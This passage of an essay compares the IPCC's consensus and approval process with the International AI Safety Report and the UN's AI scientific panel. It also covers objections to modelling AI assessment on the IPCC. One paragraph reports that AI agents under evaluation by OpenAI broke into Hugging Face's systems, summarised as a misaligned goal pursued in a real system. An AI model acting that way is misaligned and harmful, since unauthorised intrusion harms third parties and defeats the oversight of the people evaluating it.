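The shift came mainly from emphasising the higher-impact figures within a reported range. For example, if a Technical Summary gives a range for future sea-level rise, a summary might give more prominence to the top of that range. Dropping uncertainty terms contributed less, and picking the worst emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing. The claims stayed within the ranges that the IPCC had accepted.

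The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the IPCC, regards this as evidence of systematic bias. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, he reports that three models scored each pair from −2 (much milder) to +2 (much more severe), and that the summaries' average shift was between 4 and 13 per cent of the maximum, depending on the assessment. The shift is consistent but small, averaging about +0.26 at its largest. Some of it may reflect the summary's purpose, since policymakers have good reason to want to know about the more harmful outcomes.

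Galiani and his colleagues compared finished documents, so their result does not separate the authors' choices from the governments'. If the authors wrote a much stronger draft and governments then toned it down a little, the final text would still score as more severe than the Technical Summary. Comparing matched pairs also misses anything that was removed entirely, such as the Berlin chart of emissions by income, which would have left no pair to score.

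Together, the two studies are evidence against the idea that approval routinely dilutes the science, but they don't refute the narrower complaint from Berlin. Governments tend to remove findings that bear on what particular countries owe, and readers have to look for them in the Technical Summary or the chapters.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The plenary also needs consensus to set its timetable and budget, and for the seventh assessment (AR7) governments have found this harder than agreeing on the science. In each of the first six cycles, they settled the schedule in less than two years. This time they have failed to agree on one at six sessions in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

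Governments disagree about whether all three working group reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, which ends at COP33 in November 2028. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by then (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They argue that a rushed schedule would overload reviewers in poorer countries and leave researchers there too little time to publish work that the reports could cite. Saudi Arabia also argues that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying the stocktake.

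Supporters of the faster schedule, including Luxembourg and Saint Kitts and Nevis, reply that it seems short only in comparison with the last cycle, which the pandemic and extra reports had lengthened. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate. The dispute is hard to settle because a government that wants delay for its own reasons can use an argument that others make sincerely.

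Mistrust has spread to routine business. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, governments spent much of the first day arguing over whether the timeline was on the agenda. They then could not approve the minutes of three earlier sessions. France and Germany wanted the minutes to show which countries had taken which position. India replied that it does not matter how many countries spoke for or against something in a body that works by consensus.

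In Addis Ababa that October, a contact group reduced seven possible schedules to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | Jul 2028 | Sep 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | Apr 2029 | Jul 2029 |
| 4 | Apr 2028 | Jul 2028 | Oct 2028 |

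The proposed schedules barely differ on when the physical science report would be finished. Even for the mitigation report, the earliest and latest dates are only ten months apart, but the stocktake ends between them. Governments could not agree on a schedule, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session on 16 October. They had not agreed on a budget either, because some objected to any spending plan that seemed to favour one schedule.

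The budget was the more urgent problem. Without one for 2027, the secretariat could not have paid for authors' meetings or plenaries, even with money it already had. Governments met again online and reached a deal early on 4 December. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* puts the sum at $11.7 million. Skea called the deal a "severe compromise", and Carbon Brief describes the budget as only partial. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and a lack of facilities would make it hard for them to join online. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part, so most African countries were absent from the consensus.

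Governments again postponed the decision on the timeline, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had told Carbon Brief that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a slower timetable will get one without persuading the others, because the consensus rule let them block a faster one.

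## What the proposals for an AI panel take from the IPCC and what they leave out

The best-known proposals for an IPCC for AI take from the IPCC the idea of a regular, trusted review of published research, but leave out the plenary and the consensus rule. They differ over who should write the review and who should have final authority over it.

### Calls for an AI panel since 2018

Canada and France made the first official attempt in December 2018, when they announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a forum in which governments and experts ran joint projects, and did not become an assessment body.

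Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) revived the idea in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in October 2023, two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They argued that lawmakers did not understand AI well enough to regulate it. They wanted an independent body to tell governments what current systems can do, what risks they pose and how they might develop over the next three years. Like the IPCC, it would do no fundamental research and make no policy proposals.

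A week later the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a list of design principles for this body. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel that would deal only with safety and security, have stable funding and minimise "entanglement with politics". The panel would also protect companies' intellectual property, so that they felt able to share detailed information, and help produce measures of AI progress where none existed. Producing such measures goes beyond reviewing published work, but the IPCC has done something similar by helping to develop the methods countries use to count their emissions.

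The 2023 article describes only part of the IPCC. It proposes a body led by researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats" and presents the IPCC as already working that way. The IPCC's authors are scientists, but government delegates run the organisation and approve its summaries. Without those delegates, the proposed panel would be more like the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a group of six experts that preceded the IPCC and did not have to report to any government. The panel would have more money and a wider membership, but governments would have no more reason to treat its findings as their own.

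In a 2024 paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and their co-authors addressed the problem of government involvement by proposing two complementary reports. The UN would lead a broad assessment involving its member states, and independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced AI systems.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* came closer to the IPCC's approval process. An advisory council could amend the wording of the annual report, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. The council would aim for consensus on the final text and, if that failed, could approve it by the same majority. This was meant to win political support without letting one or two members get a sentence removed, which IPCC authors complained had happened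 in Berlin.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving this role to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani argues that the existing international report gathers evidence well, but that nobody has a process for getting researchers to agree on what the evidence means. NeurIPS could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. Suitable questions include which tests of AI models are sound enough for laws to rely on, and whether regulators should single out models by the computing power used to train them, as a Biden-era executive order did at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

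Bommasani draws on the IPCC's open nominations, its preference for discussion over voting and its fixed terms for uncertainty. Bommasani also thinks the IPCC secured governments' support by involving them, yet none of the pilots for NeurIPS includes governments. A consensus reached without them might persuade researchers, but governments would be free to ignore it. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, a problem that Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage.

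### The International AI Safety Report

Two bodies now produce international assessments of AI, dividing the work much as Pouget and Dennis proposed. The first came out of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

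Governments nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* but do not choose its writers. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and a separate team of more than 30 people wrote the text (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel then commented on a combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers and representatives of companies and civil society. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which develop the systems the report assesses.

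Bengio led the writers, who jointly had "full discretion" over the content, and he has ultimate responsibility for the report. The rules for the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), were more explicit, giving the chair the final decision on scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Advisers who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments also have this option in the IPCC but seldom use it.

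The United States supported the first edition of the International AI Safety Report and commented on drafts of the second, but in 2026 it declined to endorse the final version. In an IPCC approval session, an American objection could have delayed the summary. The AI report was published anyway, without the backing of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

The report also lacks some of the IPCC's checks on authors. The 2024 rules do not provide for review editors, or for publishing reviewers' comments and the writers' replies. According to the second edition, writers incorporate feedback "where appropriate". Outsiders therefore have no public record to show whether, for example, the writers softened a finding at a company's request.

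### The UN AI panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its mandate covers the opportunities and risks of AI but excludes military uses. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), both supporters and critics quickly called it an "IPCC for AI".

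Governments disagreed over how closely the UN's AI panel should resemble the IPCC. The fullest account of the negotiations is Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. He writes that the bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the global north strongly opposed any route for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, although four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at such firms in the United States.

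Oweke's account comes from one side of the dispute, but the developing countries' position is consistent with Bolin's reason for including governments in the IPCC. Rich countries' position had changed more, since the United States had pushed for an intergovernmental body in the 1980s and the global north now wanted to keep governments away from the science.

The negotiators did not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and let the UN panel write the rules itself. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides such rules. Governments still kept some influence over the UN panel. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members, hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year, and may reconsider the panel's terms in 2027. It does not edit the reports, and the United Nations' *FAQ* states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

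An open call in autumn 2025 brought more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but it voted on the appointments in February 2026. Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

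The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said the US government was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, according to the Inquirer. Two American professors are nevertheless members, since they do not represent their government.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, almost four months after first meeting. Members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported the work. The panel had yet to consult outside experts more widely, and it plans to publish its next annual report in May 2027.

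Within days, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel's preliminary report. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), asked whether governments filter the text as they do in the IPCC. The UN says they do not. The other complaints are harder to dismiss. Members must disclose their interests, but the report did not publish those declarations or explain how the panel settled disagreements. The paper also says the report hid where the experts differed by presenting a broad consensus, although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. The researchers want the panel to publish its responses to expert feedback and use calibrated language, as the IPCC does. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she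 is not opposed to the project itself.

The table sets the two AI assessments beside the IPCC.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Member governments, acting through the plenary | Commissioned by the UK government after the Bletchley summit | Created by the UN General Assembly; members are responsible for the content |
| Choice of authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the elected Bureau selects | The chair appoints the writers; governments nominate advisers | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
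| Review | Experts comment on two drafts and governments on the second; comments and replies are public | Specialists, then government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society | Mainly internal for the preliminary report, with wider consultation to follow |
| Approval | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report | No government approval; the chair has ultimate responsibility | Broad consensus of members; no UN or government approval |
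| Frequency | A full set every five to seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs on particular subjects |

### Objections to the model

The most common complaint is that the IPCC is too slow for AI. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double twelve times in a seven-year assessment cycle, to about 4,000 times the original. Between yearly reports, it would still grow to between three and eight times the previous year's figure.

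Both AI bodies have responded by publishing about once a year and adding shorter pieces when something important happens. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had released a brief on the incident, which its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The brief found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It separated what had happened from what more capable agents might do later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. The IPCC publishes nothing that quickly, and even its technical papers took about six months.

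This speed comes with less checking. Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the September brief came out in an unedited version. A yearly report could still have outside review, since the IPCC's two main reviews last about eight weeks each and both could fit into a year. The UN panel could also save time on recruitment because its members are in place for three years, while the IPCC's 2017 plan allowed almost five months for finding authors. Writers would still need time to answer comments, but a report of about 60 pages should attract far fewer than a full IPCC report.

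A second difficulty is that AI companies hold much of the important evidence. Climate scientists can measure temperatures for themselves, but outsiders often cannot repeat a company's tests on an unreleased model. Suleyman and Schmidt expected a trusted panel to put pressure on companies to share more, even before any law required it. If companies refused, the panel would collect whatever was public.

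So far this is only a hope, because both AI bodies synthesise existing research and neither can make a company hand over data. Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The IPCC requires its authors to check the quality of company reports, but that rule would help an AI panel only where its authors could check them independently.

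Experts also agree less about AI than climate scientists do about warming. Some expect it to replace all human labour within a few years, while others see it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too and reached consensus through sustained effort. Researchers who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure what AI systems do now, or on which evidence would settle a dispute.

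That reply works better for testing methods than for the size of the most serious risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasters can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a model against. Bommasani also concedes that the search for consensus has led the IPCC to concentrate on expected outcomes at the expense of extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so an AI panel that reported only what its members agreed on could leave out what governments most need to know.

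Jackson and colleagues raise a related worry about political pressure. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who liked the idea of a body that compares independent risk models and reports an overall view. But they thought the IPCC's consensus rule had made it vulnerable to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change. An AI panel would face similar pressure from governments and from the companies that build AI systems.

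The paper makes this point briefly and does not test it. Galiani and his colleagues found that IPCC summaries lean slightly towards more severe claims, which gives some reason to doubt it. The deletions in Berlin are better evidence that governments use consensus to protect their interests. The two AI bodies avoid that danger by keeping governments away from the text. But Jackson and colleagues warn that a smaller, more specialised body may struggle to win trust or get the information it needs. They leave open how to shield a panel from pressure without losing the legitimacy of broad participation.

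The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects more broadly that the IPCC is a poor guide. The IPCC's critics disagree about its faults. The workshop's experts thought its reports too cautious, while Pielke thinks they exaggerate. Its documented failures also have different causes. A panel without a plenary would avoid deletions like those in Berlin and deadlock like that over the seventh assessment. But any panel could make an error like the one about the Himalayan glaciers, and outsiders would find it harder to trace if the panel did not publish its review comments.
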